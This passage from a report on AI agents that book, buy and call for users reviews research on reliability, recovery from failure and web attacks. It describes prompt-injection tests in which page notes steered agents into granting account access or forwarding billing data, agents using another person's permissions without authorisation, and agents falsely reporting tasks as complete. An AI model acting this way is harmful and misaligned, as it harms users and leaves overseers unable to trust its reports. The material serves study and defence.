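An agent can also reach the right result by using someone else's permission. In one of Lin and colleagues' scenarios, five people are at a restaurant. Avery is allowed to view the reservation, and Blake is allowed to divide the bill by item. Gemini 3.8 Live first tried to view the reservation as Blake, and the system refused. The agent wrongly concluded that Blake couldn't divide the bill either, and it never fulfilled Blake's request. When Cameron, who had neither permission, asked how many people the booking was for, the agent looked it up under Avery's name and answered.

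That session failed overall, but many others passed despite similar breaches. When the researchers also counted any session with an unauthorised tool call as a failure, GPT-Realtime-2's success rate fell from 65.4% to 52.5%, so about a fifth of its original successes had included such a call. Gemini 3.8 Live fell from 65.0% to 46.8%, and ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0 from 50.0% to 26.0%.

### From answering calls to placing them

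The main limit of this evidence is that the agents mostly answer a company's phone and talk to simulated callers. An agent that phones a restaurant for a user is the caller, and it already has the user's name and phone number in writing. It can't mishear them, but the restaurant can. The systems in EVA-Bench said such details fairly accurately, with average scores between 0.91 and nearly 1 out of 1, and their errors were mainly in codes and other strings of letters and digits. A calling agent still has to correctly hear the time, price and conditions that the host mentions.

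A calling agent also can't edit the restaurant's records itself and has to get a person to do it. The closest parallel is the walking-directions setting in DuplexWorld. The agent has a map but can't tell which way the pedestrian is facing, and it can affect the outcome only by giving instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live got the pedestrian to the destination 98% of the time, although only 49% of its attempts were also efficient enough to pass. GPT-Realtime-2.1 got the pedestrian there 40% of the time. Nearly half of the walking conversations, including those with clean audio, ended because time ran out. The test used only nine route scenarios, but it suggests an agent can be good with its own tools and much worse at getting something done through another person.

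These tests leave out phone menus and long holds, and simulated people are more patient than a busy restaurant host. But booking a table is much simpler than sorting out a phone contract, so calling agents probably succeed at simple bookings more often than the 40–50% that the leading models achieved in DuplexWorld. Those scores may be too optimistic for calls about a disputed insurance bill.

*VoiceAgentEval* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that place calls, but the calls are from companies to customers. Its 150 cases include sales pitches, debt and fraud checks, job recruitment and repair appointments. The agents speak to five types of simulated customer, ranging from a cooperative one to an impatient one who tends to refuse. This makes the test useful for studying how an agent handles someone who didn't ask for the call, since a restaurant host is in the same position.

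The 12 language models in its main ranking exchanged text, however, so mishearing and timing played no part. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 came first with 0.888 out of 1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came last with 0.790. These aren't success rates. The score combines how well the agent followed the task with how well it conversed:

Total = 0.55 × task score + 0.45 × conversation score

Task score = 0.70 × steps covered + 0.30 × correct order

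The steps that decide whether a call achieves its purpose make up 70% of "steps covered", so they directly account for only about 27% of the total score (0.55 × 0.70 × 0.70). An agent could politely follow most of the script, fail to agree on an appointment and still score well. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Meituan, the Chinese delivery company whose staff led that work, has added an outbound-call agent to its own customer service. While one agent talks to the customer, others prepare a call, place it and bring back the answer. This is closer to running an errand for a user, although the agent still works for the company. After Meituan added the agent, its average score for correct information, proper procedure and understanding of intent rose from 57 to 80 on the company's own scale. The score doesn't measure the share of calls that achieved their purpose.

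There is even less evidence about the consumer products. Bell's launch report lists what Muse can do on a call, which doesn't show how often it succeeds. Google has counted more than a million Duplex bookings, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts. Stanciuc reported that contractors placed some of Muse's calls during testing, so a success from that period may not be the AI's.

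Journalists can test Gemini and Muse on real businesses. These tests are good for finding problems such as awkward pauses or a host hanging up, but they are less useful for estimating reliability unless they include many calls. If eight out of ten calls succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be between 49% and 94%. Reporters would also need to check each booking with the business instead of relying on the agent's summary.

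## How agents recover when a first attempt fails

An agent can often still finish an errand after its first attempt fails, but it has to notice the failure, find the cause, undo or contain whatever the attempt changed, and choose what to try next. Each step depends on the one before. For example, an agent that believes a clinic accepted its form won't look for why the clinic rejected it.

### How much repairs are worth

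An agent that gets 98% of steps right and repairs nothing finishes about 55% of 30-step tasks. Suppose it catches and repairs a share r of its mistakes. If p is the chance of getting a step right the first time, then:

effective success per step = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and repairs 80% of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 1 − 0.02 × 0.2, or 99.6%. It then finishes 0.996^30, or 89%, of 30-step tasks. It finishes 67% of 100-step tasks, compared with 13% if it repaired nothing. An agent that made no repairs would have to make a fifth as many mistakes to do as well.

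An agent can also do damage by trying to fix a step that was already correct. If the same agent spoils one correct step in 200 this way, it finishes only 76% of the 30-step tasks.

Repairing 80% of mistakes is ambitious. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that saves snapshots as it works so it can return to an earlier point. It tried to go back in 35.8% of its tasks and reached a usable state in 65.5% of those attempts, taking 2.72 steps on average. In the Chrome browser, the success rate was over 80%, perhaps because web pages change more visibly after each action. These rates exclude mistakes the agent never noticed.

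### Noticing the failure

The basic method is to check the result after acting. After choosing 14 March in a calendar, an agent can read the date box to see which date the page recorded. After a consequential action, it should also check somewhere other than the page it acted on, such as the user's order list or inbox.

Agents often rely on the message they get back after an action. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured the effect of wrong messages. They paused agents just after a save in a set of simulated everyday apps, changed the message, the database or both, and then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. When the save had not taken effect, the models finished 45% of tasks after a message that correctly reported the failure and 28% after one that falsely reported success.

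The models sometimes noticed that a success message was false. They sent the request again in 53% of runs with a false message, compared with 10% of runs with a true one. But a false confirmation still makes recovery less likely, and an agent using a website may create one itself by assuming that a click on "Submit" worked.

### Finding the cause

The right response depends on why the attempt failed. If a form rejected a badly formatted date, the agent can correct it. If the site is overloaded, it can wait. If the agent has no tool for uploading files, retrying is pointless and it should tell the user early. The form-filling agent in *Eval Analysis Summary* did recognise this problem. In at least 12 of its 13 failed runs, it ended by saying plainly that it had stopped and why, and two of these statements listed the fields it had already completed.

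*ActionEngine* (2026) describes a browser agent that writes a program for the task, so it can trace a failure to one part of the program. If a button has moved, a repair component inspects the current page, finds the button and resumes from there. If the program contains a coding error, the component edits the faulty lines. The system completed 91.2% of 655 WebArena tasks and took an average of 27 seconds. The best agent that chose its actions one at a time completed 82.7% and took 87 seconds. Both used Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the repairs.

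Telling an agent about an error may not be enough for the agent to fix it. In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used 319 saved tasks, such as filling in a weekly plan, in which an agent had already entered a wrong value. When a truthful note identified the error and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, up from 51%. A note that only identified the error had no clear effect. In a real product, the correct value often won't be available, so the gain would probably be smaller than 15 points.

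The researchers also rewrote the agent's history to look as though the agent had entered the correct value, while the plan still contained the wrong one. The share of correct entries fell from 50% to 44%. This matters for long errands because many products shorten an agent's history to save space, and a summary that leaves out a mistake the agent hasn't yet repaired can be worse than no summary.

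### Going back to an earlier point

An agent can easily undo some actions by clearing a filter, closing a menu or pressing the browser's back button. *WebOperator* (2025) separates such "safe" actions, which change only temporary state, from "destructive" ones, which change stored data and may be impossible to undo. To return to an earlier page, its agent first retraces its steps in a second browser tab and compares the result with a saved snapshot. If the page has changed and the attempt fails, the main tab is unaffected.

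Restoring a browser checkpoint doesn't reverse changes made outside the browser, such as an order placed with a shop. A second tab usually shares the first tab's account and basket, so changes made in one can affect the other. To undo an order, the agent has to cancel it through the shop, and even that may not restore everything. Cancelling a flight may incur a fee, for example, and a refund can take days.

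Agents also rarely go back without prompting. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took desktop tasks that agents had completed, returned each one to an intermediate point and pushed it off course with wrong actions. They counted a recovery as successful if the screen matched the intermediate point and replaying the rest of the original actions completed the task. The second condition catches changes that screenshots don't show, such as an altered settings file.

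Even the stronger models seldom restored the earlier state when left to continue as usual, and one specialised agent, EvoCUA-32B, did so less than 1% of the time. Telling the agents to return to a particular earlier point and showing them what it looked like raised the success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. General-purpose models gained the most, while agents trained heavily on completing tasks gained less, possibly because that training rarely involves going back.

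The benefit for whole tasks was much smaller. With a recovery step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8% and Qwen3.5-9B from 38.8% to 41.6%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 17.3% to 15.7%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and most of the changes are no larger than the variation between runs. But a poor recovery can mislead an agent. In one presentation task, the pointer was over the text alignment button on the restored screen, so the agent clicked it without first selecting any text.

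### Choosing the next attempt

An agent can start over or continue from the last point where everything was right. The replanning instructions in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) give the model both options and require it to decide whether the old plan is worth saving before it writes a new one.

When attempts are limited, continuing usually works better than starting over. Bang and colleagues gave EvoCUA-32B up to five more tries at tasks it had failed, from various starting points. It succeeded more often when it resumed partway through, such as at the step before the error, than when it started from the beginning. The advantage was largest with one or two tries and shrank with more, because each fresh start is another chance to avoid the original mistake. The researchers restored the earlier state perfectly, which an agent on a live website usually can't do.

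### When the first attempt may have worked

A test normally resets the website before each attempt, so four failures and a success count as a success at pass@5. Outside a test, the effects of earlier attempts remain. If an agent buying a television clicks "Place order" five times and the shop receives three of the clicks, the user has ordered three televisions.

Retrying is risky when the agent can't tell whether the first attempt failed. Suppose the agent clicks "Pay" and the page freezes. The request may never have reached the shop, or the shop may have charged the card but its reply never reached the browser. The agent sees the same frozen page in both cases. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed set of technical rules for networks of agents, therefore treats a missing response differently from an explicit refusal. After a missing response, the agent checks the status of the original request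 before sending another.

Agents should generally check whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it. For a purchase, this means opening the list of orders before clicking "Pay" again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built this rule into the software around a small Gemini model. After an unclear result, the software checked whether the action had taken effect and retried only if it hadn't. The study covered 300 simulated runs of two office tasks. In the most error-prone setting, the rule reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

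The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's benefit, because the researchers had told the other agent to retry without checking. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking.

### Why checking is sometimes not enough

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in a much larger simulation, with 25,930 runs involving payments, emails, support tickets and similar services. The simulation kept a complete log of what each service did, so duplicated actions could be detected even if the agent later cancelled them. The table gives the results for the six strongest models.

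| What happened to the request | What a quick check shows | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply never arrived | Usually the completed action | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out, but reported an error | Usually the completed action | 8% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds later | Nothing yet | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | No error, so no reason to check | 74% |

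The strongest models therefore handle the ordinary case very well, because they check whether the first attempt went through before they retry, and they find the completed action. This check fails when the first request is delayed. The agent correctly sees that nothing has happened yet and sends a second request just before the first one goes through.

Li also proved that better reasoning can't solve this problem. If one request has disappeared and another will arrive in an hour, every check gives the same answer for both until the hour is up. An agent that would retry the lost request within that hour would also retry the delayed one and cause a duplicate. It can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay, the service can recognise a repeat, or it stops and asks someone.

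Waiting works when the longest delay is short and known. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, 99% of runs with a two-minute wait completed the task without a duplicate. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, only 84% did so even with a one-hour wait, and runs averaged 50 minutes.

A better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If the service receives the same label twice, it carries out the action once and returns the original result both times. When Li let every service accept these keys, the models used them in 98% of runs, and the overall rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agent has to reuse the same key when it retries. In a few runs it created a new one, which prevents the service from recognizing the retry as a repeat.

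The wording of a tool's description can also affect whether a model reuses the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) offered GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an extra one. The model reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the description called the extra one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "candidate recovery key". Two related models reused the valid key every time.

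A false failure message can also lead an agent to repeat an action that already succeeded. When Pakhomov and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that a completed save had failed and changed nothing, it added the same database row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a truthful message. Automatic retries also risk duplicating actions. In Li's simulation, ordinary software that resent failed requests without telling the model cut the share of tasks done exactly once from 72% to 50%.

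Users can slightly reduce the risk of duplicates by asking the agent to do everything exactly once. Li's tasks all ended with this request. Without it, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% in cases where a check would have shown whether the first attempt had worked. But users shouldn't have to think of this, and a provider can add the request to every errand.

### A call that drops at the wrong moment

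Suppose Leila asks her agent to book a physiotherapy appointment. The agent phones the clinic and asks for Thursday at 3:15. The receptionist says, "Yes, that should be fine, I'll just put..." and the call drops. She may have saved the appointment, may still be typing, or may have abandoned the booking.

Assume there is a 60% chance that the appointment exists, and that the receptionist overlooks one existing appointment in ten when someone asks about it, perhaps because she misheard the name. The agent's options then carry these risks:

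| Next move | Chance of two appointments | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Book another time online at once | 60% | 0% |
| Call back and ask for an appointment as if for the first time | Up to 60% | 0% |
| Call back, ask whether Thursday at 3:15 went through, and book only if not | 6% | 0% |
| Ask Leila and do nothing else | 0% | 40% |

If an agent asks for a 3:15 Thursday appointment by phone but can't tell whether the receptionist saved it, making a new booking online won't help it find out, because the website confirms only the new appointment. If the website shows 3:15 as taken, that suggests the receptionist saved the appointment, although another patient could have taken the slot. An agent that assumes another patient took it and books 3:45 instead will probably create a duplicate.

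Calling back works well if the agent asks whether the first call resulted in a booking. It should give the name, phone number and time from that call and mention that the line dropped. These details let the receptionist recognise the request as a repeat, much as an idempotency key does for a server. She may also remember the call. The agent should wait a minute or two before calling, in case she is still entering the appointment.

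Asking Leila won't create a duplicate booking, and she may already have a text message from the clinic. But if she is in a meeting until four, someone else may take the slot before she answers. A sensible agent would look for a confirmation in her messages and on the clinic's website, if it has access to them, and then call the clinic back to ask whether the booking went through. It would ask Leila if the clinic didn't answer or the receptionist wasn't sure.

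If Leila never learns about a second appointment, she may have to pay a fee for missing it, and another patient waits longer than necessary.

### Switching between website and phone

When an agent can't complete an errand on a website or by phone, it can often try the other. If a clinic's online form won't accept a birth date, the agent can phone the clinic, and if a call to a garage goes to voicemail, it can look for a booking page. Sometimes only one of the two will work. Gemini, for instance, can't pay a deposit by phone but may be able to pay on the website.

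Switching between a website and the phone makes duplicates more likely because what happened on one may not show up on the other. An abandoned attempt can also block the next one. Some booking sites hold a table for several minutes while a customer fills in the form, so an agent that gives up on the form and phones straight away may hear that the restaurant is full because its own hold hasn't expired.

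Before switching channels, such as from a website to a phone call, the agent should cancel or release whatever it started, or wait for the hold to expire. It should also carry over the exact request and any reference number, and tell the business about the earlier attempt. If the agent says "I tried to book this on your website and I'm not sure it went through," a host has a reason to check for the first booking before writing down a second.

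### Handing the task to the user

A handoff makes sense when the agent lacks something only the user can provide, or when every remaining option could cause a duplicate. Li's simulation included an operator who could find out what had happened. When a service offered no way to check, the strongest models asked the operator in 87% of the runs in which the service had already acted or was about to. All the models together duplicated 13% of these uncheckable actions. They duplicated around 30% of the actions they could check, because they relied on checks they made too early.

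An extra safety feature can discourage an agent from consulting its operator. Li tested software that told the model the state would be verified before any retry. GPT-6 Sol then consulted the operator on 3% of delayed requests, down from 12%, and duplicated 71% of them, up from 50%. The software couldn't detect a request still in transit either, but the assurance apparently made consulting the operator seem unnecessary.

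When an agent hands an unfinished task back to the user, it should explain where things stand. If it only says "I couldn't complete the booking," the user has to start again and might repeat the agent's mistake. After a failed call to a clinic, for example, the agent could explain that the clinic may have booked Thursday at 3:15, but the call dropped before the receptionist confirmed it and nobody has answered since. It could also include the clinic's phone number and a button to call it. On a website, the agent can leave the form open at the step that failed, with everything else filled in.

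### Muse's hidden human callers

An agent can also hand a task to a person without the user knowing. Meta tested this in September 2026 with phone calls from Muse, according to *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report carried by KSL and based on internal company posts.

Meta's employees had been trying Muse's calling feature since August, and some members of the public received it in the days after Muse launched on 8 September. The calls ran into problems, and one employee wrote that his insurance company's staff "keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". In mid-September, Meta told employees that Muse could now pass a request to a trained person, who would place the call. The company switched this on for half of its staff and let them opt out.

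That same week, Meta executives announced publicly that they were expanding the test of Muse's calls. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, reports that an internal post described a "human agent layer" for completing calls. He couldn't establish how often people made the calls. The posts describe a test among employees, so they don't show that contractors handled calls for the general public.

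Employees objected mainly over privacy. "We are one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers," one wrote. Another reported that a tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call, and was worried about information shared on the assumption that an AI would call. Meta had promoted Muse partly for its security, which included giving each user's agent a separate virtual computer, and staff feared the human callers would undermine that promise. When Meta said the contractors were trained to keep data safe, an employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. The same employee pleaded with the company to let users choose whether people could make their calls.

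The test also went wrong when an employee asked Muse to negotiate his internet and cable bill. The transcript showed that the human caller had made a racist reference.

A vice president in Meta's AI division apologised to him and promised that the contractor would no longer work on Meta's projects. She conceded that "it was a miss" to begin the test without proper disclosures, and wrote that Meta had withdrawn the feature for now. She explained that the feature was appealing because some tests suggested human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She said the AI's rate was lower, but didn't say by how much. Part of the gap must come from businesses that hang up on an AI, which a better model wouldn't fix.

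Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to gather feedback so Meta could add protections before any public release. He said the company would launch the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures". He may be right about the overall response, since reporters tend to quote the objections. But as Stanciuc notes, he didn't specify what the disclosures would contain or who would receive them.

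Meta tried something similar in 2015, when it was still called Facebook. It began testing M, an assistant in its Messenger app that relied on human "trainers". Media outlets later estimated that people carried out around 70% of the tasks. Stanciuc reports that M never got beyond about 30% automation, remained a limited test and closed in 2018.

TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) describes other companies that have relied on people behind automated services. The US Department of Justice alleged that workers in the Philippines and Romania manually completed many purchases for Nate, an app that advertised automatic shopping. In 2023, Presto Automation disclosed that off-site staff had to help with about 70% of the orders its AI took at drive-through restaurants.

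Human callers are expensive at scale. If a million users each needed one ten-minute call a month, the calls would take about 167,000 hours a month, the work of roughly 1,000 full-time employees. A company could more easily afford human callers if they handled only the calls that the AI failed to complete.

If an AI agent's call fails, having a person call instead could be a good way to recover. The user would need to know before the call, so that she can choose to make it herself. For example, Muse could tell her that an insurer hangs up on AI callers, offer to have a contractor call, and list the details the contractor would see. The provider should also count such calls separately when it reports how often its AI succeeds.

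### What a report of success should prove

An agent can do all these steps badly and still report success. In Li's simulation, agents reported the task complete in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something. In 80%, they also listed nothing as uncertain, so the user would have had no reason to check her bank statement.

Agents also report success when nothing has happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In the airline and retail settings, agents claimed success in 45–48% of the conversations in which they had failed. That share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model designed to reason before answering. The Qwen model often explained in its reasoning why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

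The share was only 3% in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the state of the service independently. This is encouraging, but telecom was the only setting in the test that allowed such checks, and it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Having a second AI read the conversation is a poor safeguard against false successes. When Advani had AI judges flag the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the best judge caught 13% of the false successes. The judges tended to rate conversations as less suspicious when they ended with a confident message. A simple program that looked for telltale word patterns caught 72%, but half of the conversations it flagged were false alarms.

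Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which AI models built other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Claims to have checked everything also need evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of their reports on those runs either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap.

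Even a real check can mislead if the agent makes it too soon. In one experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), agents had to repair a database fault that an outside process reintroduced about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault after a test happened to succeed in the moment before the fault returned. A booking can also disappear after it is made, for example if a restaurant's system releases the table because the deposit didn't go through. For anything important, the agent should check again later and say in its report when it last checked.

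Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts reporting that Meta's Muse agent made up information about purchases and messaged employees about orders they had never placed. Some employees feared that it was mixing up different people's accounts. If a message about an order doesn't link to it, the user can't quickly tell whether the purchase is real.

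The agent should include evidence from the business in its report to the user, such as a reference number, a confirmation email or the entry in the user's account. It should also mention earlier attempts that may have left something behind, anything still unconfirmed, and whether a person made the call. For Leila, the agent might write, "You have an appointment on Thursday at 3:15. The first call dropped, so I called back, and the receptionist found one booking in your name. The clinic texted you a confirmation at 11:42." If no text had arrived, the agent should leave out the last sentence and tell her that the receptionist's word is the only evidence.

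## Web pages that mislead the agent

A web page can mislead an agent into doing something its user never wanted, even if the agent fills in a form correctly and receives a genuine confirmation. Browser agents are exposed to this because they act on pages and also reason from their contents. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents together, and has to work out which words express the user's wishes. A hotel's page may include content the hotel didn't write, such as guest reviews, advertisements and a map from another company. Anthropic counts every page, embedded document, advertisement and script as a possible route for malicious instructions.

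In a delegated session, the agent has the user's authority on each site where she is signed in. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading another site's pages. But Hossen (2026) points out in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that an agent can read a page on one site and then act on another, so a stranger who wrote something on the first site can influence what the agent does on the second.

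### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds. In the original example, by the programmer Norm Hardy, a compiler (a program that turns source code into working software) had permission to write to a billing file. It also let users name the output file, so anyone who entered the billing file's name could make the compiler overwrite that file.

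"The Confused Deputy" (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to a protected file and let its user name the output file. Nothing checked whether the compiler should use its permission on the file the user named. A browser agent can be misused in the same way, because it acts with the authority of the user's signed-in session while a web page may determine what it approves, buys or sends. The shop or bank receives what looks like an ordinary request from its customer.

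### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in a page, message or call that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It is a little like a phishing email aimed at the agent. An attacker can reach many users with one piece of text on a public page, because it can affect any agent that reads it.

In June 2026 Hossen tested agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on purpose-built sites. In one task, the user wanted a summary of a page, and a short third-party note on the page steered the agent towards giving an outside program access to the user's account. In another, the user wanted the agent to finish setting up a billing system, and a similar note steered it towards sending the account's billing events to an outside address. Without a defence, the agents took these actions in all 73 runs. In 92 runs with a harmless note instead, they never attempted either action.

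The agent should have hesitated at the access page, which displayed a code containing the word "privileged". One version also included an instruction to review the details before approving. The agent approved anyway and presented this to the user as progress on her task.

A rate of 73 out of 73 shows that agents can fail every time under some conditions, but it isn't an estimate of how often they fail on the open web. Hossen used only one note for each task, and the test service never required a password or a second check. On another version of the pages, a different note worked in 4 of 10 runs with Haiku and in none of 10 with GPT-5.4.

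### Defences against injection

**Separating instructions from page content.** The simplest defence is to tell the model that page text is untrusted and that only the user's request can authorise an action. When Hossen added such an instruction, Haiku still granted access in 7 of 10 runs, and it failed to complete 1 of 10 grants that the user had requested. On pages whose labels and wording made the parties' roles more obvious, only 1 attack in 10 succeeded with the same instruction, so a developer who tested only on those pages would have thought it worked well.

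A precise request from the user may help a stronger model avoid being misled. When the user named one account and the page requested access to another, GPT-5.5 detected the mismatch and declined in all 8 runs. Haiku complied with the page's request in all 5 runs.

Developers can also mark off untrusted text before the model reads it. Microsoft calls its version of this spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Other developers add separate filters. Anthropic uses probes that check incoming content for injected instructions and, in some products, a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them. Where both are used, an attack has to get past both. These filters require extra computation and may block something harmless.

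**Limiting which sites a task may use.** An agent that can open only a few sites has fewer places to do damage, but the list of allowed sites has to be narrow. Hossen's agents could open only the test's own sites, but these included the site where the harmful action took place, so every undefended attack still succeeded. For the summary task, allowing only the page to be summarised would have prevented all 53 access grants. A site list couldn't have prevented the other 20 attacks without also blocking the setup work, which required the settings site. Narrow lists suit errands where the user can name the site in advance, such as buying groceries from her usual shop, better than open-ended searches, such as finding the cheapest hotel in Lisbon.

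Hossen's most effective defence checked requests at the service and didn't change the agent. Before the agent started, the service received a list of exactly what the user had authorised, such as giving a named program access to a named account. It then refused any request that wasn't on the list. The agents were misled as easily as before and sent 103 harmful requests in 70 runs, since some tried again after a refusal. The service rejected all of these requests, and it accepted the authorised action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

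This works like the spending conditions in AP2, which ordinary code enforces even if the agent is mistaken. The approach requires services to recognise that an agent is acting and to receive the list through a channel that no page can alter. Hossen's test met both requirements. Users also have to be more specific, because a request to "finish the setup" authorises no particular address, so the service would refuse even a legitimate one.

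An attacker can still influence the agent's report after the action is blocked. After 49 of the 53 blocked access attempts, the agent told the user in its final answer to approve the access as a next step. The user might well follow this advice because it came from their own assistant. A misled agent could also misdescribe an action when it writes a confirmation, so the service should tell the user directly what it refused.

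### Deceptive design

A page can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Deceptive designs, often called dark patterns, steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make. If a shop automatically adds a warranty to the basket, an agent that correctly clicks "Check out" buys the warranty along with the item the user wanted. The pre-ticked €12 cancellation policy on the Lisbon race form works the same way.

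*Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) cites two earlier measurements. In one, individual deceptive designs worked on six web agents 41% of the time on average. In the other, more than 70% of the tested tasks ended with an undesirable outcome. The paper's own undefended agent, which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, did somewhat better, with unwanted outcomes in 29.5% of tasks with one deceptive design and 54.4% of tasks with several.

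Ordinary success rates can hide this problem. In tasks with one deceptive design, the agent completed 80.7%, but only 60.2% without adding something the user hadn't asked for, so about a quarter of its successes included an unwanted extra. A state check that tested only whether the right item was in the order would have passed them.

### Correcting the page before the click

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced Veer, a defence that corrects a page's settings so the agent can carry on. Veer first uses the user's original request to work out what she has authorised, and nothing on a page can add to that. Before each action, it predicts what the action would do given the page's current state. If clicking "Check out" would also buy a warranty, Veer plans how to remove the warranty while keeping the rest of the basket. It then makes the changes in the browser, checks that each one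 took effect, and returns control to the agent.

The researchers tested Veer on two collections of simulated sites. The first two rows below come from shopping, news, streaming and health sites, and the third comes from shopping tasks alone. Each cell gives the rate without Veer, then with it.

| Test | Unwanted outcome | Task completed | Completed with no unwanted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive design (88 cases) | 29.5% → 4.5% | 80.7% → 86.4% | 60.2% → 85.2% |
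| Several deceptive designs (68 cases) | 54.4% → 14.7% | 66.2% → 72.1% | 38.2% → 67.6% |
| Shopping tasks (315 cases) | 37.5% → 0.3% | 47.6% → 41.0% | 28.6% → 41.0% |

The agent completed fewer shopping tasks with Veer, partly because 90 of them had no specified safe way to finish after the agent encountered the deception. Stopping may be the best result in those cases. In the other 225, completion rose from 50.2% to 57.3%, and none ended with an unwanted outcome.

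Correcting the page matters because blocking a bad click usually leaves the errand unfinished. In the first test, completion was 86.4% when Veer corrected the page and 51.1% when it only blocked clicks. VIGIL, another defence, cut unwanted outcomes in the shopping tasks to 9.5%, but the agent then completed only 10.2% of the tasks. Spotlighting lowered the rate of unwanted outcomes only from 37.5% to 35.6%. This isn't surprising, because a ticked box isn't an instruction and stays ticked when it is marked as untrusted.

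Veer adds computation because it assesses every action before the agent takes it. It can use only what the browser reveals, so it would miss a charge that the shop doesn't show there. When a page combined several deceptive designs, about one task in seven still ended badly. Users' requests are also often vague. Someone who asks for "a laptop with everything I need" may or may not want the warranty, and Veer can't tell which from the page.

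### Pages that change before the click

Even a legitimate page can mislead an agent by changing while the model is processing it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang et al.) gives an example from the Forbes home page, where an advertisement loads late and covers part of the page. An agent that has already decided to click there opens the advertisement instead. A person would normally notice and wait. A malicious site can time such a change deliberately.

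The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. The seven that clicked at positions on the screen failed all 14 cases. The other three, which named the element they wanted to click, avoided the five failures caused by a moving layout but failed the other nine cases, in which a value changed or a code or puzzle expired. In one, the agent was to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price was $500 when the agent read the page and $700 when it clicked, so naming the right button didn't keep it within the limit.

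Their defence checks for changes to the page just before the agent acts. While the model thinks, software in the browser records changes to the page's text, elements and layout. If it has recorded any relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. The researchers tested this on an agent that had failed every case, running each case ten times, and the failure rate fell from 100% to 0%. Warning the model in its instructions that pages might change made no measurable difference.

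The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds a model typically spent thinking. It still leaves about 0.13 seconds in which the page can change. Browsers could close that gap by letting an agent attach a condition to a click, for example that the button and its details are unchanged, and refusing the click if the condition no longer holds.

The larger drawback is needless interruptions, since a rotating advertisement unrelated to the purchase can set off the check. Instead of alerting the user, an agent could reread the page and decide again, but on a page that changes every few seconds it might never get to act. The 0% is also only the rate of wrong actions, so it doesn't show how many errands the agent finished.

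### Injection rates for recent models

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed injection rates for browser use. Its test has 129 scenarios, each containing attacks prepared by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives these results for models using extended reasoning:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, strongest safeguards |
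|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |

Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Opus 5 in several areas, yet attacks on it succeeded about eight times as often, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to mislead. The safeguards closed nearly all of the gap in attack success, which is a good reason to judge the whole product and not only the model inside it.

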